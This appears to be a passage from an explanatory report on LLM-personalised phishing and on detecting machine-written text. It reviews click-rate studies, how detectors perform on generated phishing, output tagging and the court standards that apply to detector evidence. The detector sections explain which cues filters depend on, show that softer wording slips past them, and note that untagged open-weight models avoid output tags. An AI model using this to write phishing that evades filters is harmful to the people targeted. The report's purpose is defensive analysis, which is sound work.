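*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., USENIX Security 2026) reports lower click rates from a much larger field test, which targeted 7,741 staff of a German university as part of its security training.

| Emails | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored, by a model | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
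| Tailored, by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The two generic emails did about equally well, which doesn't suggest that machine authorship alone helps an attacker. The comparison is imperfect because the model's email invited recipients to a survey, while the human one was a password scam resembling earlier training exercises.

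Czybik and colleagues report that using a model to tailor emails almost tripled the click rate, but the real effect was probably smaller. Only people with information about them online could receive a tailored email, whereas most of the generic emails went to people without any. The groups who had such information but received generic emails clicked 3.3% to 7.6% of the time, or about 6% on average. Compared with them, tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8. It made little difference for the people with the most information online, who clicked on 6.3% of tailored emails and 5% to 6% of generic ones.

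The researcher who wrote tailored emails by hand did more than twice as well as the model, although with 99 recipients the true rate could be from 17% to 34%. In the smaller experiment, by contrast, the experts only tied with the model, probably because they wrote one email to suit many recipients, while the researcher in Germany spent seven minutes on each person. The German team also generated its tailored emails with open-weight models that it ran itself, so a stronger model might have narrowed the gap.

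Other experiments also had mixed results. In an earlier experiment by Heiding's group, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), 30–44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT, and 69–79% clicked on emails that people had designed using a set of persuasion rules. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) studied emails that appear to come from inside the recipient's organisation. According to Czybik and colleagues, it found that a model's messages could match human ones in a university.

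None of these click rates can be applied to an ordinary workplace. The German university had warned its staff about the exercise, which probably reduced clicks, but it had also set its spam filter to let every message through. A click also doesn't mean that a password was stolen. Many other studies don't measure clicks, and Chen and colleagues complain that researchers often only ask whether people find an email credible or can tell that AI wrote it. Someone may recognise a chatbot's prose and still follow the link, because many honest senders write that way.

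The volunteers in the 101-person experiment also explained their decisions. About 40% of those who got an email written by a model said the personal details made them trust it more. The sender was the most common reason for suspicion, since the researchers had to write from their own domain.

### Phishing detectors on generated messages

Most filters try to decide whether a message is malicious, and many learned to do so from phishing that people wrote. Chen and colleagues tested ten of them on both human and generated messages. Five came from academic research, including SecureNet and XGBoost. The other five, which the review calls industrial, included the spam filters SpamAssassin and Rspamd. The team ran each one as released, without retraining it, and scored it with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*:

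MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP is the number of phishing messages the detector caught, and FN is the number it missed. TN is the number of legitimate messages it passed, and FP is the number it wrongly flagged. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. The detector in this report's first inbox example, with 180 correct flags and 98 wrong ones, would score 0.76 for recognising generated text.

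Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on generated messages than on human-written ones. SecureNet, which scored highest on human-written phishing, got 0.78 on those messages and 0.53 on generated ones. The exception was Phishing Email Agent, which scored poorly on both, with 0.22 on human-written messages and 0.27 on generated ones. The researchers acknowledge that differences in topic or source may explain some of the drop, because the human-written and generated messages came from different public collections.

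Two narrower tests avoid that problem. In one, researchers reworded the same 1,600 phishing messages in three ways, and the detectors' results changed significantly with the method. In the other, only the model writing the messages changed. SecureNet caught 7.4% of the phishing that DeepSeek wrote, while XGBoost caught 87.8%. These catch rates don't show which filter is better, because a detector that flags almost everything also catches most phishing, and SecureNet was the best academic detector overall. However, a detector's good result on one model's messages is weak evidence of how well it will detect another's.

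The detectors worked best when a message openly asked for something. The researchers compared generated phishing messages that both SecureNet and PhishingV3, the best industrial detector, caught with those that only SecureNet caught. Signs of urgency were 23 to 41 percentage points less common in the messages PhishingV3 missed, depending on the model that wrote them, and references to logins or accounts were 17 to 34 points less common. A conversational style made no significant difference. PhishingV3 seems to have relied on the usual demands, and it failed when the same request was worded more softly.

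Models also change legitimate mail, which makes persuasive wording a weaker sign of phishing. In human writing, phishing scored higher than legitimate mail on every combination of persuasion techniques that the researchers reported. In generated writing, most of these differences shrank, vanished or reversed. For example, a measure of friendly, likeable wording was 0.70 higher in generated phishing than in human phishing, but 0.81 higher in generated legitimate mail than in human legitimate mail. A filter that treats friendly wording as suspicious will therefore flag more legitimate mail as senders start using chatbots.

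These failures are hard to predict from published accuracy figures. Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers keep reporting near-perfect accuracy while malicious email remains an unsolved problem. One reason is the choice of test material. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) reports 94% accuracy in a test meant to resemble real use. The legitimate emails came from the energy company Enron in 2001 and 2002, and the phishing emails from 2015 to 2024, so a classifier could do well just by recognising the period or the company. Legitimate emails also made up 83% of the test, so a filter that never flagged anything would have been 83% accurate.

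A general-purpose language model can also serve as a filter. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious each of 381 emails was, including some written by models. It judged about 97% of them correctly and raised no false alarms. This is good evidence that a model can recognise phishing, but only 18 of the emails were legitimate, so the test provides almost no evidence about how much legitimate email a model would block. A model with a true false positive rate of 15% would still have about a one in twenty chance of raising no false alarms on 18 legitimate emails, and at that rate it would wrongly flag nearly 1,500 of the 9,900 legitimate emails in the example above.

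### Checking the sender and the request

A fraudster can freely change the wording of an email, but still has to send it from somewhere and ask the recipient for something. According to VPN Central's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage*, Microsoft advises relying less on odd wording and more on behaviour, delivery infrastructure, context and unusual use of passwords.

Mail servers can already check part of this through *sender authentication*. A domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its mail, a key for verifying its digital signatures, and instructions for handling messages that fail the checks. A forged message from the supplier's own domain should then fail, however well a model wrote it. The checks don't help if the fraudster registers a lookalike domain or breaks into the supplier's real account, because messages sent from either can pass. The false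 David Epstein's messages would also have passed, since they really did come from Gmail.

*PiMRef* (2025) introduced a detector that addresses this by checking the sender's claimed identity against a knowledge base instead of looking for typical phishing language. If an email claims to come from a bank but its address is not on a domain that the bank uses, the mismatch is suspicious however well the email is written. The method needs an entry for the claimed sender, so it suits famous brands better than a small Polish supplier. A company could fill some of the gaps from its own list of suppliers, but a message from a supplier's hijacked account would still match.

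Links and attachments remain useful evidence, although filters have to do more to trace them than before. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which emails with QR codes drew about as much engagement as emails with ordinary links. A filter that reads only the text would miss the address inside the code. Attackers also share infrastructure, so defenders can disrupt many attacks at once. Microsoft says that one subscription service for phishers, Tycoon2FA, accounted for about 62% of the phishing it was blocking each month at the service's peak. In March 2026 the company worked with Europol and others to seize 330 of the service's domains, which did not require knowing who or what had written the emails. Microsoft later credited the operation with contributing to declines in several major phishing techniques.

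Some fraudulent messages contain no link, so the recipient has to check the request itself. The clerk in the earlier supplier example does this by phone, which works even when the email comes from a hijacked account, as long as the clerk doesn't use a phone number from the email.

### Marks for phishing output

An ordinary watermark shows only that a system generated a text, which is weak evidence of malice. Paladin, a 2025 proposal by Pang and colleagues, would mark phishing in particular. According to Chen and colleagues, the developers modify a model so that certain triggers in a request for phishing lead it to put a hidden tag in its answer. The provider can use the trigger to identify the request and block the text before it goes out. If the text gets out, a mail filter that has been given the tag can check for it.

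The tag would be much stronger evidence of malice than knowing that a model wrote the email. In the example of 10,000 emails, models wrote 50 of the 100 malicious ones. If 30% of those 50 came from models with tags, and the tag survived in 90% of them, a filter would find about 13 or 14. If one legitimate email in 10,000 also had a tag, perhaps because a security trainer had asked for a mock phishing message, there would be about one false alarm. A tagged email would then be malicious about 93% of the time, compared with 2.5% for an email known only to be generated. But the filter would miss the other 86 or 87 malicious emails, which would have no tag. These figures are also invented.

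How many phishing emails Paladin catches depends on which model the attacker chooses. Paladin changes the model itself, and its developers applied it to versions of Llama and Qwen, so even an open-weight model could come with tags. But people already have copies of untagged models, which nobody can recall. The German field test assumed an attacker who runs open models privately, avoiding hosted services for secrecy, and such an attacker could choose an untagged model. A developer who does add tags must also find a way for the model to recognise a phishing request. Heiding and colleagues observe that only the sender's intentions separate a good phishing email from a legitimate one. A request for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice may not reveal those intentions.

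### Scams that take many messages

A long scam may include no malicious message for days or weeks. Each of the first "Epstein" emails to Poldrack contained praise for a book and a friendly question. A filter that checked each email separately could have correctly classified its text as harmless and still missed the scam.

Making the filter stricter with each message is a poor solution because false alarms accumulate. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of honest messages, and its errors are independent, an honest conversation of thirty messages has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Friends and colleagues exchange far more messages than that, which raises the chance further.

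Chen and colleagues compared how persuasion develops in generated phishing emails and in generated scripts for *vishing* (voice phishing). In the longer vishing conversations, appeals to authority and friendliness were strong from the start. Reciprocity, meaning offers of help that make the victim feel obliged to cooperate, rose from 0.24 in the first malicious turn to 0.61 in the sixth, on a scale from 0 to 1. The emails and vishing scripts came from different collections, and models wrote all the conversations, so the results are only weak evidence of how real scams unfold. Still, they suggest that a detector should consider the order of messages as well as their content.

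Warnings may not be enough once a conversation has started. The review cites an experiment with automated phone calls in which about half of the people called disclosed sensitive information, and a third did so despite a clear warning.

A more promising defence is to keep a record of the whole conversation and look for changes in it. Useful facts include who the contact claims to be, whether anyone has verified this, when the conversation moved to another app, and when the contact first asked for money, a password or a login code. None of these proves a scam, since honest people also change apps and ask for money. But when a contact of three weeks asks for money and nobody has met them, that is a good reason to stop and check, even if every earlier message was innocent.

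The main practical difficulty is access to the whole conversation. If a scammer starts by email and continues on a private messaging app, the mail filter can scan only the opening of the conversation. Microsoft reported in mid-2026 that attackers were expanding into Teams, its workplace chat service. A company can monitor its own chat service, subject to employment and privacy law, but private messages would have to be checked on the recipient's device, as with hijacked accounts.

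## Reporting the finding to a court, a platform or a security team

The clerk who receives the Polish supplier's email has to decide within hours whether to pay, while a court may ask about it two years later. Suppose an examiner has tested a detector on similar emails. It flagged 8 of 400 that staff at Polish suppliers wrote unaided and 320 of 400 that models generated. It also flagged the suspect email. A flag is 40 times as probable if a model generated the email as it is if someone at a Polish supplier wrote it unaided (80% ÷ 2%). The examiner can give this figure to a security team, a platform or a court, but each will use it differently.

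### Three readers

An alert to a security team about suspected payment fraud should start with the instruction to hold the payment and phone the supplier. The detector result can follow in one line, with a note that the hold doesn't depend on it. The team should also record the file's hash, the detector's version and score, the time, and who made each decision, so that a manager can later check whether such holds catch fraud or mostly delay honest suppliers. If the case goes to court, the examiner should write a full report instead of reusing the alert.

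A platform acting against an account has to name the rule that the account broke. Finding that a model wrote a post justifies action only if the platform bans generated text or requires a label on it. If the rule is against fake identities, login and payment records usually matter more than that finding. If the detector's false positive rate on posts were also 2%, a platform that checked 50,000 human-written posts a day would wrongly flag 1,000 of them. The platform should therefore tell users which post it acted on, under which rule and on what evidence, and let them appeal to someone who did not make the first decision.

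Kirichenko argues that failing to detect a machine-written text does little harm compared with falsely accusing a writer, because proving one's own authorship is harder than disputing it. That seems right for a platform deciding whether to hide a post. It is wrong for a firm that could lose a large payment if it misses a machine-written message but only a few minutes if it raises a false alarm.

A judge first has to decide whether to admit the evidence. The court needs the likelihood ratio, the two hypotheses it compares, and the tests that produced it. The examiner should leave the starting odds to the court.

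### The Daubert and Kumho Tire factors

In US federal courts, the judge keeps unreliable expert evidence from the jury. The Supreme Court set out the usual factors for assessing reliability in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Mikros lists five: whether the technique is testable, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and its acceptance among the relevant scientists. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to technical and experience-based expertise and left judges free to decide which factors suit a case.

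Since 2023, Rule 702, which governs expert evidence, has also said explicitly that the party offering the evidence must show that it more likely than not meets the rule's reliability requirements. This standard applies to the expert's method, not to the claim that a model wrote the email, so a judge could admit a well-tested likelihood ratio of 3.

Anyone can test a detector by running texts of known authorship through it and counting the mistakes, but usually nobody can check its verdict on a disputed text. Grant makes the general point with weather forecasts, which can be checked the next day, whereas nothing can confirm a "prediction" of the weather on a particular day in medieval Warwickshire. Support for a verdict on a disputed email therefore has to come from the detector's record on similar emails.

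Peer review is less consistent across detectors. The Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT papers give enough detail for others to rebuild the detectors. For commercial classifiers, outsiders have mostly published audits of the results, such as the one by Jabarian and Imas. Reviewers of an audit can check how the results were counted, but they can't examine the classifier's training texts or parameters.

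Most detector evidence will probably succeed or fail on its error rates. Many have been published, but each applies only to the kind of text it was measured on. Pangram flagged none of Epoch AI's longer human passages as AI-generated, but it wrongly flagged some of the very short ones in Jabarian and Imas's audit. An expert who cites the Epoch AI result in a case about a two-line message has not given the court a known error rate for text that short.

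Standards for detecting LLM-generated text are weak. Vendors choose their own thresholds and minimum text lengths, and examiners have no agreed protocol for cleaning a text before scoring it. The British and European guidance on evaluative reports helps examiners state a conclusion but does not cover how to run a detector.

Acceptance depends on whom the judge counts as the relevant scientists. Mike Perkins, who studies academic integrity at British University Vietnam, told NPR (2025) that his field now regards these tools as "not fit for purpose". The same report cites a poll in which more than 40% of US teachers of grades 6 to 12 had used a detector in the previous school year, but use by teachers doesn't establish scientific acceptance. Researchers also use detectors to estimate how much of the web is generated. They can correct an average over thousands of pages for detector errors, but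 that correction doesn't help someone judge a single page.

An expert who doesn't use software still faces these questions. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the federal evidence rules, points out that a witness who relies on experience must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis. A frequent chatbot user who claims to recognise generated prose might do this with a record of correct answers on texts of known authorship, which would give the judge more to rely on than the witness's confidence.

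### The stalled federal rule

Rule 702 clearly applies to an expert who uses a detector, but not so clearly to an office manager who pastes an email into a detection website and tells the jury the score. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, describes this gap in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). He notes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

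Proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by requiring a party that offers a machine's output without an expert to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements if the output would count as expert opinion coming from a person. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and the public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026.

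In comments on the proposed rule, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already offering such evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. A few other commenters saw no problem to solve yet. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that some critics feared the rule would make it easier to do without an expert, and that Andrea Roth of the University of California, Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this".

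On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to send proposed Rule 707 forward. It revised the draft so that a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, with other proof, such as convincing validation tests, accepted only in exceptional circumstances. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was then more than three years from taking effect. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project by November, so the rule is not law and may never become law.

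The committee's draft note is still a good list of what a judge might ask about a detector. The judge might ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, and whether its training data represent the people involved. Other questions are what records the system keeps, whether somebody can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access. An examiner who tested the detector on Polish suppliers' emails can answer the question about validation well, but may be unable to find out what data a commercial detector was trained on.

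The committee is also keeping a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for claims that a generative model fabricated evidence, including text. The party making the claim would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. A detector's flag might help with the first step, but text can be generated without being fabricated. If the finance director had a chatbot draft her payment order, a detector would be right to flag her email as generated, but the email would still be authentic.

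### Canada's approach

Canadian judges have no new rule for AI and deepfake evidence, but non-binding guidance from the Canadian Judicial Council advises them to apply the existing tests of authentication, reliability, weight and chain of custody, along with cross-examination. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) explains that the guidance addresses the risks that someone may pass off a fake as genuine or dismiss genuine evidence as fake. It cites *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario decision in which the court accepted that deepfake technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

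American courts can reach the same result under existing rules. In *United States v. Peterson*, a 2019 case that the US committee cites, an appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. For the same reason, saying only that a chatbot could have written an email should not be enough. Judges can already use the Canadian approach, but they have to work out for themselves what makes a detector reliable, which the draft American note is meant to explain.

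### Rulings on detector evidence

The decided cases mostly concern institutions that punished someone after a detector flagged their work. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), a New York trial judge annulled a university's finding against Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism. Turnitin had scored his essay as 100% AI-generated. Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors, which both gave a 0% chance that AI had written the essay. The university upheld the finding and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

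Marber gave several reasons for annulling it. The professor who accused Newby had later undermined the accusation by encouraging him in an email to contest the finding. The university had denied Newby an adviser of his choice and had not considered the two contrary results. The same official had also made the decision and ruled on the appeal. The court considered only whether the university had acted rationally and followed its own rules, so it did not decide whether Turnitin is reliable. Newsday reports that the university called Turnitin "reliable, accurate and an important tool" and said that the professor had also considered the essay's content.

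The two 0% scores were not strong evidence of innocence, since nobody had shown how often those detectors miss generated essays. The university should still have weighed them, because it had promised in its code to decide on the preponderance of the relevant information.

Schools have won other cases. *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), from the commercial site GradPilot, counts one clear win for a student, two for schools and three pending cases in the US. It says that every decision was decided on process and that no court had ruled a detector unlawful. In one of the schools' wins, a state appeals court upheld the University of Minnesota's expulsion of a student, Yang. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuit Myths* attributes that result to the university's use of human judgement alongside the flag and a process that the court found adequate. The courts did not test a detector against the *Daubert*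 factors in any of these decisions.

Some institutions don't treat a detector's flag as sufficient proof. The University at Buffalo told the ABA Journal, for *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*, that instructors need additional evidence to meet its preponderance standard. According to the law firm Archer, Turnitin has also cautioned that its score is not proof of misconduct. Where cheating is rare, a flag alone can fall short of the preponderance standard, which requires that misconduct be more likely than not. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 40 raises a starting probability of 2% to only about 45%, but it would raise a starting probability of 20% to about 91%.

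Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of model cases on AI, describes a dispute in which the court examined a platform's detector evidence. A user named Tang had written a post of just over 200 characters about holiday work and driving lessons. The platform hid it as unlabelled AI content and barred Tang from posting for a day. The court accepted that the user agreement allowed the platform to check for generated text. It also said that a user should normally offer some initial evidence of authorship, such as drafts or source files, but that Tang could not reasonably have any for an off-the-cuff reply.

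The platform controlled the tool and judged its output, so the court expected it to explain the result. The platform submitted the algorithm's official registration, but the court could not connect it to the dispute. The platform's human reviewers had looked for very obvious human emotion, a standard the court found had no scientific basis. The court held the platform in breach of contract and ordered it to restore the post and delete the violation from its records. The platform appealed and then withdrew the appeal. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Copyright* notes that such cases guide other courts but do not bind them.

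### Detectors that outsiders cannot inspect

The Beijing platform might have done better to give a number, such as how often its tool flags short replies that people are known to have written. An examiner can measure this without knowing how the detector works. If the accuser also supplies the test texts and results, an accused student can repeat the test or argue that the texts were unsuitable. This partly answers the complaint in the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *AI Detection Tools and Academic Punishment* that accused students can't challenge an opaque percentage, though the complaint is fair when the accuser supplies only the percentage.

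In its draft note, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules similarly advises that a judge should usually reject output from a process that nobody can explain. It adds that the party offering the output might overcome this if an expert described how the developers trained the system and showed through validation studies that it makes few errors.

Vendors can reasonably withhold a classifier's parameters, because an attacker could use them to adjust a text until it passed. The risk of evasion is a poor reason to hide the version number, the error rates or the kinds of writer whose work the detector misjudges, since determined attackers can already test their drafts on any detector with a public website. A court could also order the vendor to let the opponent's expert run several hundred texts through the detector in confidence, and the draft note suggests research licences as another form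 of access. If the vendor refuses all of this, the examiner should use a different detector.

A detector may also change between the test and the hearing. Suppose the examiner scored the supplier's email with version 3 of a commercial product, and version 4, the only one still available a year later, classifies the email as human-written. The error rates for version 3 don't apply to the version 4 result. The examiner would have to run all 800 comparison emails through version 4, calculate a second likelihood ratio and report both ratios. Saving the raw output and version number on the first day makes it possible to report both. An open-weight detector is easier to defend because the examiner can archive the whole program, but it may be less accurate.

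A detector's accuracy can change even if the vendor doesn't update it. The University of Kentucky warns that detectors' effectiveness shifts as developers release, alter and retire language models, often in much less than a semester. For a disputed email, the relevant models are those available when the email was sent. If the detector fails on a model released later, that does not weaken the original result.

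Examiners should also report every detector they tried. If five detectors each wrongly flag 2% of human emails, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one will flag a given human email is nearly 10%. An examiner who ran all five but reported only the one that flagged the email would make that chance look like 2%.

### A model report

The table sets out a short report on the supplier's email beside one that claims too much. All the details are invented.

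| Part | Sound report | Overclaiming report | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material received | The firm supplied the original file of one 212-word email dated 5 October 2026, with headers, and said that it suspected fraud. The examiner hashed the file on receipt. | "The client forwarded a fraudulent email." | Assumes the fraud. Forwarding may also have altered the text. |
| Hypotheses | H1: a model generated the text wholly or mainly. H2: a Polish supplier's clerk wrote it in English without a model. | "We checked whether the email was AI." | Names no alternative and doesn't say whether polished text counts as AI. |
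| Method and version | Open-weight detector, version 2.1, archived with its settings. The examiner fixed the threshold on 9 October and scored the email on 10 October. No other detector was used. | "We used industry-leading detection software." | Nobody could repeat the test or know how many tools the examiner tried. |
| Comparison data | 400 emails by Polish suppliers from before 30 November 2022, 400 from four current models, and 200 human emails that a model had polished. None of them helped to set the threshold. | "The vendor has tested the software on millions of documents." | Gives no error rate for emails like this one. |
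| Result | The detector flagged the email. It also flagged 2% of the human emails and 80% of the generated ones, so a flag is about 40 times more probable under H1 than under H2 (95% interval: about 20 to 80). | "It is 98% certain that AI wrote the email." | Turns a 2% false positive rate into a probability of authorship, which is the prosecutor's fallacy. |
| Limits | The detector flagged 55% of the polished emails, so a flag is only about 1.5 times more probable for generated text than for polished text. Emails from 2022 may differ from current ones. | "False positives are extremely rare." | Gives no number and ignores honest clerks who polish their English with a chatbot. |
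| Not examined | Who sent the email, whether anyone broke into the supplier's account, whether the bank details are genuine, which model was involved, and any provider's records. | "A criminal used ChatGPT to impersonate the supplier." | Names a model, a culprit and a purpose without testing any of them. |

The polished emails matter most if the supplier's clerk admits to using a chatbot to correct her English. The relevant figure is then 1.5, because the ratio of 40 applies to a comparison that is no longer at issue. If she instead says that she wrote in Polish and used translation software, the examiner cannot give a figure until somebody has tested the detector on translated emails.
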